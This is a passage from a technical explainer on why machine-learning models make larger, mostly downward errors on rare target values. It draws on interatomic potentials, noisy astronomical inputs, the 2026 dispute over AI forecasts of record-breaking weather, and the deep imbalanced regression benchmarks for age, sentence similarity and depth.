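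Adding training data in one region can reduce errors mainly in that region. In *FP-DeErr*, Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) looked only at atoms with forces above 1 eV/Å, which make up 6.1 percent of the older training dataset and 26.8 percent of MatPES. On such atoms in MatPES, the M3GNet architecture had an average error in force size of 0.98 eV/Å after training on the older kind of data and 0.43 after training on MatPES. The second figure is optimistic because it was measured on the model's own training data. On displaced structures from OMat24, models trained on OMat24 had errors of 0.10 to 0.20, while models trained on MatPES had errors of 0.51 to 0.70. UMA, which was trained on OMat24, had the largest error of all eleven models on MatPES, 1.13, mainly because of a few very large errors.

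High pressure also moves structures out of the region where training data is dense. *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (2025) found that every model it tested became steadily less accurate as pressure rose from normal to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million atmospheres. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) notes that most of these potentials were trained mainly on structures near equilibrium, and that benchmarks limited to such structures at ordinary pressure also cover only a small part of the possible atomic arrangements.

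### When a few added examples are enough

A single structure could correct CHGNet's slope because the model already had the general shape of the forces right and one number described its error. DFT results also have almost no random scatter, unlike house prices. If the agency's model underpriced every large house by 20 percent, the shortfall on a house worth 700 thousand euros would be 140 thousand. That is about as large as the noise in one sale, so a single extra sale would give little information about it. Averaging 25 sales would determine the shortfall to within about 28 thousand.

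How the extra examples are chosen also matters. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, adapted a potential trained on solid crystals to a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. They collected up to 50 extra structures in two ways. In one, all the structures came from simulations run with the original model. In the other, they retrained the model after about every ten structures and continued the simulation with the retrained model. The second method is a simple form of active learning, in which the current model is used to help choose which examples to collect next.

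The original model had a root-mean-square energy error of 21.2 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom on 22 separate test structures. Adding ten structures halved this to about 10, whether they came only from the original model's simulations or from repeated retraining. With structures from the original model only, the error was still 10.2 after 50 structures, while repeated retraining reduced it to 6.0 after 21 and 5.8 after 50. The original model's simulations kept returning to arrangements that its own bias favoured, so adding more of these structures could not correct the remaining error. Models trained on these structures also produced chemical reactions in simulation that do not happen in reality. Errors in the forces depended mainly on the number of structures and were nearly the same for both methods. The study covers one liquid and one base model, and it compares five short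 simulations with one long one, so the starting points also differed.

The same concern applies to MatPES, because Kaplan and colleagues took its snapshots from 300 kelvin simulations that ran on an earlier potential. They expect structures from hotter simulations to remove the slight softening that remains. Barroso-Luque and colleagues say it is unclear whether active learning does better than random sampling at the scale of OMat24.

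## Why rare outcomes are underpredicted even by an ideal model

More examples reduce a model's errors in a sparse region, but some error would remain even with unlimited data, and at extreme target values that error is mostly in one direction. The estate agency's model would still underprice the house by the lake, however many sales records it had. Most very expensive houses have some advantage that floor area does not show, so even a model that predicts the exact conditional mean underprices them on average.

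### Sorting cases by their outcome

A simple example has one input and some noise:

$$Y=X+\varepsilon$$

Suppose $Y = X + \varepsilon$, where the input $X$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal prediction of $Y$ is $X$, since the noise averages out to zero. But among cases where $Y=3$, the ideal prediction averages only 1.5, because the input and noise have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. More training data would not help, because the model already predicts $X$ exactly.

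The shortfall appears only if one sorts the cases by outcome. Among the cases with a prediction of 3, the outcomes average exactly 3.

The same thing happens with any ideal model of a noisy target. If one plots its predictions $m(X)$ against the outcomes and fits a line, the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m(X),Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

which is the share of the target's variance that the inputs explain. In the town, with prices that rise by 2 thousand euros per square metre and a noise variance of 20,000, floor area explains about 29 percent of the variance in prices. The slope is therefore 0.29, and on the fitted line a house that sold for 200 thousand above the average has a predicted price only 57 thousand above it. Better inputs raise the slope. If the noise variance in the first example fell from 1 to 0.25, predictions at $Y=3$ would average 2.4.

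Van Velthoven and colleagues give a version of this argument for extremes. Let $\mu$ be the ideal mean forecast in one particular situation and $u$ a threshold that the outcome may or may not exceed. Then

$$\mu-\mathrm{E}\big[Y\mid Y>u\big]<0$$

because the mean of all possible outcomes is lower than the mean of only the high ones. Raising $u$ removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. With $X=0$ in the example, outcomes above 1 average 1.53 and outcomes above 2 average 2.37, while the forecast is 0 throughout. Underprediction that gets worse as events become more extreme is therefore compatible with a perfect forecast of the mean. The proof covers one forecast situation at a time, so a curve that pools many places and dates need not fall steadily.

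Without noise, this source of error disappears. The forces in the atomic simulations follow almost exactly from the positions of the atoms, so an ideal model would have a slope of 1, and the softening that Deng and colleagues measured was a real defect. Age can't be determined exactly from a photograph, or price from floor area, so in those tasks any measure that groups errors by the true target, such as balanced MAE, includes some error that no model could avoid with the same inputs.

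### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the extremes that occurred also rewards the wrong forecasts. The table compares four ways of forecasting $Y$ in the example.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, cases with $Y=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, the ideal mean | 1 | 2.75 |
| $2X$, an exaggerated forecast | 2 | 2 |
| Always 3 | 11 | 0 |
| $X$ plus fresh random noise | 2 | 3.75 |

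The exaggerated forecast doubles the overall error but beats the ideal one at $Y=3$, and a forecaster who always predicts 3 is perfect there. Lerch and colleagues (2017) discussed this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that evaluating only on observed extremes favours methods that predict extremes more often.

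For someone who needs warning of high outcomes, a probability is more useful than an exaggerated mean. When $X=1.5$, the ideal mean forecast is 1.5, but the chance of an outcome above 3 is 6.7 percent, about four times the chance across all cases. That may be high enough to justify a precaution.

### How common targets pull predictions towards them

Bayes' rule expresses the effect in terms of label density:

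$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The ideal prediction for an input $x$ averages over every target $y$ that could have produced $x$. It weights each target by how readily a case with that target produces $x$ and by how common the target is.

Suppose a dataset has nine photographs of 60-year-olds for each photograph of a 70-year-old, and a blurred photograph could equally well show either age. The best prediction is 61, which is nine years too low if the person is 70 and one year too high if the person is 60. Now suppose a sharper photograph shows features that are 99 times as common in 70-year-olds as in 60-year-olds. Given the dataset's 9 to 1 ratio, the odds are 11 to 1 that the person is 70, and the best prediction is about 69.2. The more common age strongly affects the prediction only when the photograph is ambiguous.

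With ten times as many photographs of each age, the ratio would still be nine to one and the prediction for the blurred photograph would still be 61. Adding photographs of only 70-year-olds would raise the prediction. When the input is ambiguous, a model can be right on average for the original mix of ages or for an even mix, but not for both. Loss functions that correct for label density are designed for the even mix.

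The example $Y=X+\varepsilon$ works the same way. An input of 1.5 is most likely when the outcome is 3, and if all outcomes were equally common, the best prediction for that input would be 3. But outcomes near 1.5 are 5.4 times as common as outcomes near 3, which lowers the average outcome for that input to 1.5.

The strength of the pull has a simple form when the input is a reading $r$ of the target itself with normally distributed error of variance $s^2$. A result known as Tweedie's formula gives

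$$\mathrm{E}[y\mid r]=r+s^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log p(r)$$

where $p(r)$ is the density of the readings. The best prediction moves from the reading towards more common values, by an amount that depends on the size of the error and on how steeply the density changes. If readings become half as common with every 10 units and the error has a standard deviation of 5, the shift is 1.7 units. The pull is towards the nearest dense region, which need not be the overall mean. Around a rare range that lies between two common ones, it acts outwards on both sides.

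### Noisy inputs

Measurement error in the inputs makes them more ambiguous. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, worked out the consequence for astronomy, where models often estimate a star's properties from a noisy spectrum. Suppose the target is $\beta$ times the true input, but the model sees only $x_{\mathrm{obs}}=x_{\mathrm{true}}+\delta$, where the error $\delta$ has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and the true inputs have standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{range}}$. The least-squares slope is the covariance of observed input and target divided by the variance of the observed input. The error does not change the covariance, but it adds $\sigma_x^2$ to the variance, so the fitted slope is on average $\lambda\beta$ with

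$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\mathrm{range}})^2}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation bias or regression dilution. $\lambda$ is 0.99 if the true inputs vary ten times as much as the error, 0.9 if they vary three times as much, and 0.5 if the two vary equally. It does not depend on the number of training examples or on noise in the target. For a curve of degree $n$, Ting derives an approximate factor in which the squared ratio of error to input variation is multiplied by $n^2$. When the inputs vary ten times as much as the error, a cubic term therefore loses about 8 percent of its size, compared with 1 percent for a straight line.

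Ting drew the true inputs evenly from a fixed range, so uneven label density cannot have caused the shrinkage. The spread of the training data still matters, because a wider range of true inputs raises $\sigma_{\mathrm{range}}$ and brings $\lambda$ closer to 1.

Using several inputs that carry the same signal with independent errors reduces the problem. In simulated stellar spectra with temperature held fixed and 10 percent noise in each wavelength pixel, the slope of predicted against true iron content was 0.63 with the 10 most informative pixels and 0.85 with 100. When temperature also varied, by up to 2,000 kelvin either way, the pixels no longer rose and fell together, and the slope was only 0.81 even with 100 pixels and 1 percent noise.

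Neural networks shrink their predictions in the same way. In Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons learned the rule $y=2x$ from 1,000 noisy examples, and its predictions followed the formula for $\lambda$ closely. Penalizing large weights made no difference. The paper's remedy, LatentNN, treats each true input as an unknown $z_i$ and estimates all of them together with the network $f$ by minimizing

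$$\sum_i\frac{(y_i-f(z_i))^2}{\sigma_y^2}+\sum_i\frac{(x_i-z_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

The second term keeps each estimate close to its measurement, and the first lets the estimate move if that helps explain the target. LatentNN needs to know the size of both errors. With one input, it restored the slope to about 1 even when the noise was as large as the signal. On simulated spectra with 10 percent noise, the slope was at least 0.95 with 10 or 30 pixels but only about 0.5 with three pixels, where an ordinary network's slope was 0.2. Ting chose LatentNN's settings by how large a slope they gave on validation data, so these figures do not measure how close the individual predictions are.

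The shrunken slope predicts better than the corrected one when new cases are as noisy as the training data. Suppose the true inputs and their measurement errors both have variance 1, and the target equals the true input. The shrunken prediction, $0.5\,x_{\mathrm{obs}}$, has a mean squared error of 0.5, while the corrected one, $x_{\mathrm{obs}}$, has an error of 1. No straight line has a smaller error than the shrunken prediction, and if everything is normally distributed, no other function does either. Yet the shrunken prediction still averages only 1.5 among cases with a true value of 3, as in the first example and for the same reason.

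The correction is useful when the true relationship matters more than the individual prediction, or when future inputs will be cleaner. If a better telescope measured the inputs without error, the shrunken rule would have a mean squared error of 0.25 and the corrected rule would have an error of zero. The correction also matters when the predictions are used to count stars of each kind. Ting estimates that, with 10 pixels and 10 percent noise, a star with 1 percent of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements would appear to have about 3 percent. A catalogue of such predictions would contain too few of the oldest and rarest kind of star.

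### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In 2026 a dispute about AI weather forecasts centred on sorting by outcome. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They took local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and checked how well each model forecast later events that broke them. According to the summary by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI models were strong overall but underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented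 weather.

Critics object that the forecasts were of different kinds. The three AI models each give a single value near the centre of the possible outcomes. GraphCast is trained to minimize squared error, which favours the conditional mean, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimize absolute error, which favours the median. HRES is a physical simulation that follows one possible future in full detail. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that understating extremes is a direct result of forecasting the mean and need not indicate a fault in the model.

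The example $Y=X+\varepsilon$ suggests that this objection explains only part of the finding. The ideal mean exceeds 3 in 0.13 percent of cases, while the outcome exceeds 3 in 1.7 percent, so a mean forecast predicts far too few records. A forecast that adds random noise to $X$, as a single simulation roughly does, exceeds 3 exactly as often as the outcome. But it is no better on the extremes that occur, because when $Y=3$ it also averages 1.5, and its squared error is larger than that of the mean. If HRES is closer to observed records, it must either contain more information or predict extremes too strongly.

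For temperature, the answer depends on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are scored against. One option is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and an older physical model, which most AI models train on. The other is ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions that HRES starts from. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, though Biegert and colleagues note that HRES also outperformed the AI models when all were scored against the same reference.

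Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using forecasts two days ahead. On heat records in ERA5, GraphCast had a root-mean-square error of 1.42 degrees and HRES had 2.27. When they measured errors for the same events against the operational analysis, GraphCast had 1.40 and HRES had 0.87.

For wind, HRES had a smaller error than the AI models on observed records, whichever reference was used. It also predicted 4,438 record-breaking winds in a year when ERA5 contained 2,676 and the operational analysis 5,096. The AI models predicted between 1,096 and 1,344. Part of HRES's advantage on ERA5 records may therefore come from predicting strong winds too often.

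### Scoring a whole distribution

A fairer test gives every model the chance to state probabilities. The standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=\mathrm E|Z-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm E|Z-Z'|$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and engression, the extrapolation method of Shen and Meinshausen, minimizes the same quantity. The score is proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes it on average by giving the true distribution. For a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error.

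The threshold-weighted CRPS focuses on extremes by counting only the part of the integral above a threshold $u$. This equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every forecast value and outcome below $u$ to $u$. Suppose the threshold is the local record of 40 °C, and a forecast has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.45 degrees. If it stays at or below 40 °C, the score is 0.60 degrees, a penalty for the false alarm. Researchers fix the threshold in advance from past weather and average the score over all cases, including those where no record is broken, so exaggerating the extremes does not improve the score on average. A related measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and 1 if the event occurred or 0 if it did not.

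### What the probabilistic tests found

Biegert and colleagues kept the deterministic models and converted their forecasts into distributions. The conversion assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a distribution shifted upwards. Within that constraint, it chooses the distributions with the lowest CRPS on the test data. They scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES on 2020 forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and every lead time from one to ten days.

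These scores measure how much information a forecast contains about extremes, but they overstate its practical value because the conversion used the outcomes of 2020. A forecaster could not have issued those distributions at the time. If the conversion is fitted only to earlier years, it can assign probability only to values that had already occurred, so it gives a new record zero probability for every model. The result still shows that high forecasts went with high outcomes even among extremes.

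The other two groups tested ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble on forecasts of 2022 temperatures over land, up to five days ahead. They also tested the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to 2018 and 2019. They defined records as the highest values from 1979 to 2017 for each place, month and hour, and checked the forecasts against the operational analysis.

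| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |

The ranges in the second column cover the different lead times, and the improvements are relative to the uncorrected IFS ensemble. The temperature observed in London during the heatwave of 19 July 2022 exceeded the forecasts of all 50 IFS members 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave it substantial probability.

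The share of missed records is also calculated only from cases where a record occurred, so an ensemble that always predicted heat would do well on it. The corrected IFS ensemble missed as few records as the AI models partly because it forecast too many records. The Brier score and the last column do not have this weakness, and they also favour the AI models.

The results against ERA5 were less clear, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record cases in 2022 and the operational analysis 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Readings from 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent check, and the AI ensembles again did better. They missed 50–52 percent of station records, compared with 62–63 percent for the IFS ensemble. All three ensembles missed far more records at stations than in the gridded data.

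Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage lasts when records are broken by larger margins. They tested four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini) on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They measured how far each value lay beyond the 1979 to 2021 record in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes, with ERA5 as the main reference.

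For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34 percent with the threshold at the record and by 55–62 percent with it two standard deviations higher. The larger gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 cases, each one grid cell at one time, reached that level, and most of the gain came from avoiding the false alarms of the IFS ensemble, which had forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution was 18 percent worse than the IFS ensemble's, although that comparison selects cases by outcome.

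The evidence for cold is more direct. WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold-weighted score of 0.38 degrees on the 203 cases at least two standard deviations beyond the record, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74. Over all cases, it was 42 percent better than the IFS ensemble.

For wind, the AI advantage faded. In two-day forecasts at the record threshold, three of the four AI ensembles were 16–19 percent better than the IFS ensemble, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29 percent worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5 percent worse. WeatherNext 2 also forecast such winds more than five times as often as they occurred, so its error there was overprediction. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the IFS ensemble at every margin and lead time tested.

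### Local records and extrapolation

The replies undermine the argument that growing underprediction of records proves a limit on extrapolation, since a perfect forecast of the mean can show the same pattern. They also show that the best AI ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at least when compared with the operational analysis and weather stations. That comparison covers only one year, and ECMWF's ensemble has since moved to a finer grid.

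A local record does not necessarily test whether the AI models can extrapolate, because they train on data from the whole globe. The United Kingdom had its first 40-degree day in July 2022, but 40-degree days elsewhere were common in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits beyond the training distribution. They suggest retraining models without extreme events, as Sun and colleagues did with strong tropical cyclones.

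That experiment also separates the two causes of underprediction. Sun and colleagues selected by outcome when they chose 20 Category 5 storms for the test, which may partly explain why even the networks trained on all the data underpredicted the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong storms were tested on the same 20 storms but forecast much lower strength, and that difference came from the missing examples rather than the selection.

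## The benchmark datasets and what plain models score on them

Research on imbalanced regression started with small tables. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) was, by its own account, the first survey of the field to cover regression as well as classification. Researchers in this tradition still test on tables of a few hundred or a few thousand rows. *Imbalanced Regression Pipeline Recommendation* (2025) lists the number of rare cases in many of these datasets, including 17 of 303 rows in a cholesterol dataset and 55 of 1,030 in a concrete strength dataset. Seventeen cases are too few to measure how a model's error changes across the target range.

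Much of the work on neural networks instead uses five larger datasets that Yang and colleagues published in 2021, in the same paper as their study of age features.

### Five datasets with uneven targets

IMDB-WIKI-DIR and AgeDB-DIR contain photographs of faces, and the target is the person's age. (DIR stands for deep imbalanced regression.) STS-B-DIR contains pairs of sentences from headlines, captions and similar texts, each with a similarity score averaged from several people's ratings. In NYUD2-DIR, the model uses a photograph of an indoor scene to predict the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. SHHS-DIR pairs overnight recordings of brain waves, heart activity and breathing with a general health score from a questionnaire.

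| Dataset | Target range | Interval width | Training examples per interval | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | 0–186 years | 1 year | 1 to 7,149 | 191,509 | 11,022 |
| AgeDB-DIR | 0–101 years | 1 year | 1 to 353 | 12,208 | 2,140 |
| STS-B-DIR | 0–5 | 0.1 | 1 to 428 | 5,249 | 1,000 |
| NYUD2-DIR | 0.7–10 metres | 0.1 metres | 1.13 million to 146 million pixels | 50,688 images | 654 images |
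| SHHS-DIR | 0–100 | 1 | 0 to 275 | 1,892 | 369 |

Yang and colleagues left the training data uneven but built balanced test sets, in which all target values are meant to be about equally common. They balanced the depth test set exactly by drawing 9,357 pixels from every interval. Ages are harder to balance, because if a dataset has only one photograph of a given age, using it for testing leaves none for training.

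Benchmark results are grouped by how many training examples each interval has. The many-shot region contains intervals with more than 100 examples, the medium-shot region those with 20 to 100, and the few-shot region those with fewer than 20. (A "shot" is a training example.) The rule comes from image classification, where *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) applied it to datasets with as few as five images in some classes. On one of these datasets, a plain network correctly classified 40.9 percent of test images in many-shot classes, 10.7 percent in medium-shot classes and 0.4 percent in few-shot classes.

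Two of the regression datasets use different limits. On STS-B-DIR, the few-shot region ends at 30 sentence pairs instead of 20. On NYUD2-DIR, "few" means under 10 million pixels and "many" means over 26 million. Even the rarest depth has more than a million training pixels, although pixels from the same photograph are far from independent.

### Errors of plain models by region

A plain model is trained with an ordinary loss and no correction for imbalance. Yang and colleagues used the image network ResNet-50 for both age datasets and trained it mainly with absolute error. For the other datasets, they used networks suited to text, depth images and sleep recordings.

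| Dataset | Error measure | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | MAE, years | 7.23 | 15.12 | 26.33 | 8.06 |
| AgeDB-DIR | MAE, years | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 | 7.77 |
| STS-B-DIR | mean squared error | 0.851 | 1.520 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| NYUD2-DIR | root-mean-square error, metres | 0.591 | 0.952 | 2.123 | 1.477 |
| SHHS-DIR | MAE, points | 12.47 | 13.98 | 16.94 | 15.36 |

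In four of the five datasets, the error rises steadily from the many-shot to the few-shot region. The increase is largest on IMDB-WIKI-DIR and NYUD2-DIR, where few-shot error is about 3.6 times many-shot error, and smallest on SHHS-DIR, where it is about 1.4 times. On SHHS-DIR, predictions are off by 12 points out of 100 even for common scores, so sleep recordings probably contain limited information about how people rate their own health.

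The overall error on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, 8.06 years, is close to the many-shot error because it is an average of the three regional errors, weighted by each region's share of the test set. The published absolute and squared errors imply that about 91 percent of the test photographs come from many-shot ages, 8 percent from medium-shot ages and 1 percent from few-shot ages. The few-shot error of 26.33 years is therefore based on only about 100 photographs. On AgeDB-DIR the few-shot share is 7 or 8 percent, about 160 photographs. Although both test sets are called balanced, they contain few photographs of rare ages, so the overall error reveals little about performance at those ages. Balanced MAE avoids this problem by averaging the error within each interval and then across intervals.

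Yang and colleagues also tested the plain model on photographs with the same age distribution as the training set. Its MAE was 5.84 years overall but 30.54 years at few-shot ages.

Other researchers have since trained plain models on the same datasets. On AgeDB-DIR, the many-, medium- and few-shot errors were 6.66, 9.30 and 12.61 years for Dong and colleagues and 6.88, 9.28 and 12.38 years for Alahyari (2025), in *More Data or Better Algorithms*. Both sets of results are close to the original. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, Dong and colleagues again came close, with a few-shot error of 26.11 years, but Alahyari's was only 18.21. Alahyari's overall error implies that about 4 percent of the test photographs were medium-shot instead of 8 percent, so the test set or the regions probably differed.

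The pattern also appears in tabular data. Dong and colleagues built balanced test sets for four small datasets and trained a plain network on each. On abalone, where the usual target is the number of growth rings in the shellfish's shell, the few-shot MAE was 7.97 and the many-shot MAE was 0.88. On house prices the two errors were much closer, at 0.37 and 0.27. On aerofoil noise the medium-shot error, 5.03, was slightly below the many-shot error, 5.11.

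Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, plotted error on the abalone dataset for 20 narrow target intervals. Above the common value of about 10, the error grew almost linearly with the target, as it would for a network that predicted nearly the same value for every rare case.

### The exception in sentence similarity

On STS-B-DIR, the squared error is much larger for medium-shot (1.520) than for few-shot (0.984). The absolute error is also larger for medium-shot, at 1.043 against 0.771. *Variational Imbalanced Regression* (2023) lists a similar result for a deep ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, with squared errors of 0.846 for many-shot, 1.496 for medium-shot and 1.032 for few-shot.

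The exception does not appear in later runs of the plain model, where the error rose as examples became scarcer. Across the many-, medium- and few-shot regions, Alahyari's squared errors were 0.920, 0.938 and 1.039, and those of Dong and colleagues were 0.963, 1.000 and 1.075. Dong and colleagues give 20 pairs as the limit of the few-shot region, which might have moved some intervals into a different group. Alahyari's regions, however, are apparently the original ones, because the regional and overall errors fit the same test-set proportions, about 17 percent medium-shot and 7 percent few-shot pairs. The network was also of the same kind, yet the medium-shot error fell from 1.520 in the original run to 0.938 in Alahyari's, so the difference must come mostly from how the networks were trained.

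Small test samples add uncertainty. Seven percent of 1,000 pairs is about 70. If the prediction errors are roughly normally distributed, a mean squared error computed from 70 pairs has a standard error of about 17 percent, which makes the few-shot result of 0.984 hard to distinguish from the many-shot result of 0.851.

There is also reason to expect only a small gap on this dataset, because averaging several people's ratings produces some scores more often than the scores next to them. An interval with few pairs may therefore lie between two intervals with many, and the network can then learn about the rare scores from the pairs on either side.

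### Comparing ages with classes

Yang and colleagues tested how much neighbouring target values help by comparing ages with categories that have no natural order. They drew one training set from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and another from the IMDB-WIKI photographs of people aged 0 to 99. The two sets had identical label densities, so each age had as many examples as the class with the same number. They then trained a plain ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on balanced data.

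Across classes, the correlation between test error and label density was −0.76, so classes with more images generally had lower errors. Across ages, it was only −0.47, and the error changed much more smoothly from one age to the next. A rare age next to common ones had a lower error than expected from its own number of images.

The difference arises because photographs of 41-year-olds look much like photographs of 40-year-olds. A regression network also has one output for all ages, so a change that moves its prediction towards 41 for one face tends to do the same for similar faces. A classifier has separate output weights for each class and learns little about one class from examples of the class numbered next to it.

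Yang and colleagues measured part of this benefit by treating each age as a separate class. On the subsampled age photographs, a plain classifier had an MAE of 15.94 years, and the plain regression network had 14.64. On sentence similarity, the classifier's squared error was 1.926, about twice the regression network's 0.974.

To count neighbouring examples as well, they smooth the label density:

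$$\tilde p(y')=\int k(y,y')\,p(y)\,dy$$

Here $p(y)$ is the number of training examples with target $y$, and the kernel $k(y,y')$ is a weight that shrinks as $y$ and $y'$ move apart, so $\tilde p(y')$ is a weighted average of the counts around $y'$. Their usual kernel is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two intervals, cut off two intervals from its center. For ages, the count at the age itself gets about 25 percent of the weight, the count at each age one year away gets about 22 percent, and the count at each age two years away gets about 15 percent.

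Suppose a dataset has five photographs of 40-year-olds and 400 for each of the ages 38, 39, 41 and 42. The smoothed count for age 40 is about 301. If the dataset also has five photographs for each age from one to five, the smoothed count for age three is 5. Ages three and 40 have the same label density, but only age three is in a sparse region in any useful sense.

Smoothing the density strengthened the correlation for ages from −0.47 to −0.83. Yang and colleagues conclude that the smoothed density reflects the imbalance a regression network faces, and they use it to weight the training loss. But this result comes from one dataset, and an error curve that changes slowly with age will tend to match a smooth count better than a jagged one. The stronger correlation therefore doesn't establish that two years is the right distance to smooth over.

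Smoothed density plays roughly the same role for targets as the local count $n\,p(x)$ played for inputs in the neighbour average, but cases with similar targets may not have similar inputs. In the town, a house of 240 square metres typically sells for 580 thousand euros, the same price as the house by the lake. More sales of such houses would raise the smoothed density at that price but would not help the model learn how a lake view affects price.

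### Ages missing from training

The extreme case of sparse data is a target value with no training examples. Yang and colleagues drew new training sets from IMDB-WIKI-DIR, giving them age distributions with one to four peaks, in some cases with gaps between the peaks. They trained plain networks on these sets and tested them on the original test set, which included ages missing from the training data.

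When the distribution of training ages had two humps, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 9.32 years at ages with training data, 16.13 at missing ages between known ones, and 18.19 at missing ages beyond the known range. The table gives the MAE for all four training sets.

| Humps in the training ages | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Missing, between known ages | Missing, beyond known ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
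| 1 | 6.05 | 11.43 | 14.76 | – | 22.67 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 11.78 | 15.35 | 16.13 | 18.19 |
| 3 | 7.01 | 9.81 | 11.93 | – | 20.11 |
| 4 | 7.23 | 9.73 | 10.85 | 8.23 | 18.78 |

Missing ages beyond the known range always had the largest error. A gap inside the range can add very little error. With four humps, the error at missing ages between known ones was 8.23 years, lower than at ages with up to 100 photographs. The gaps were probably narrower with four humps, so a network that placed faces roughly in order of age would get the missing ages about right. With two humps, the error in the gap was only slightly higher than at ages with fewer than 20 photographs. Each column groups different ages in different rows, so small differences between the figures mean little.

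### Other reasons for large errors at rare ages

Incorrect labels are one possible reason for the regional errors. The ages in IMDB-WIKI-DIR go up to 186, and nobody has lived that long. In *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool explain that they compiled the original collection by downloading photographs of actors and other well-known people and calculating each age from the date of birth and the year of the photograph. They say they cannot vouch for the ages, because some dates are wrong and many pictures are stills from films that took years to make.

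*Unsupervised Facial Biometric Data Filtering for Age and Gender Estimation* (Bešenić, Ahlberg and Pandžić) points out that a wrong year usually causes a small label error, but a wrong face can cause a large one. If the software picks out the son's face in a photograph of an actress with her son, the label may be 30 years too high. *FP-Age* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2021) traces many such mistakes to the face detector, which tended to select large, frontal, middle-aged faces when a photograph showed several people. A nearby adult's face could therefore be labelled with a child actor's age. A network that correctly estimated the adult's age would then seem to have overestimated a child's, which looks exactly like shrinkage toward the mean.

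Wrong labels do the most damage at rare ages. If mistakes added five wrongly labelled photographs to every age, they would make up under 0.1 percent of the photographs at the most common age, which has more than 7,000, but half of those at an age with only five genuine ones. Wrong labels affect the test set as well as the training set, so part of the few-shot error may be unavoidable for any model.

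Lin and colleagues built a cleaned version of the collection, with 287,683 images and ages from 0 to 97. They trained six age models on it and on a random sample of 300,000 uncleaned images, then tested both versions of each model on a separate set of faces. The MAE was between 6.81 and 9.84 years after training on cleaned data and between 10.83 and 12.19 after training on uncleaned data. Yang and colleagues had removed images with low face-detection scores, but that filter wouldn't catch a clearly visible face of the wrong person.

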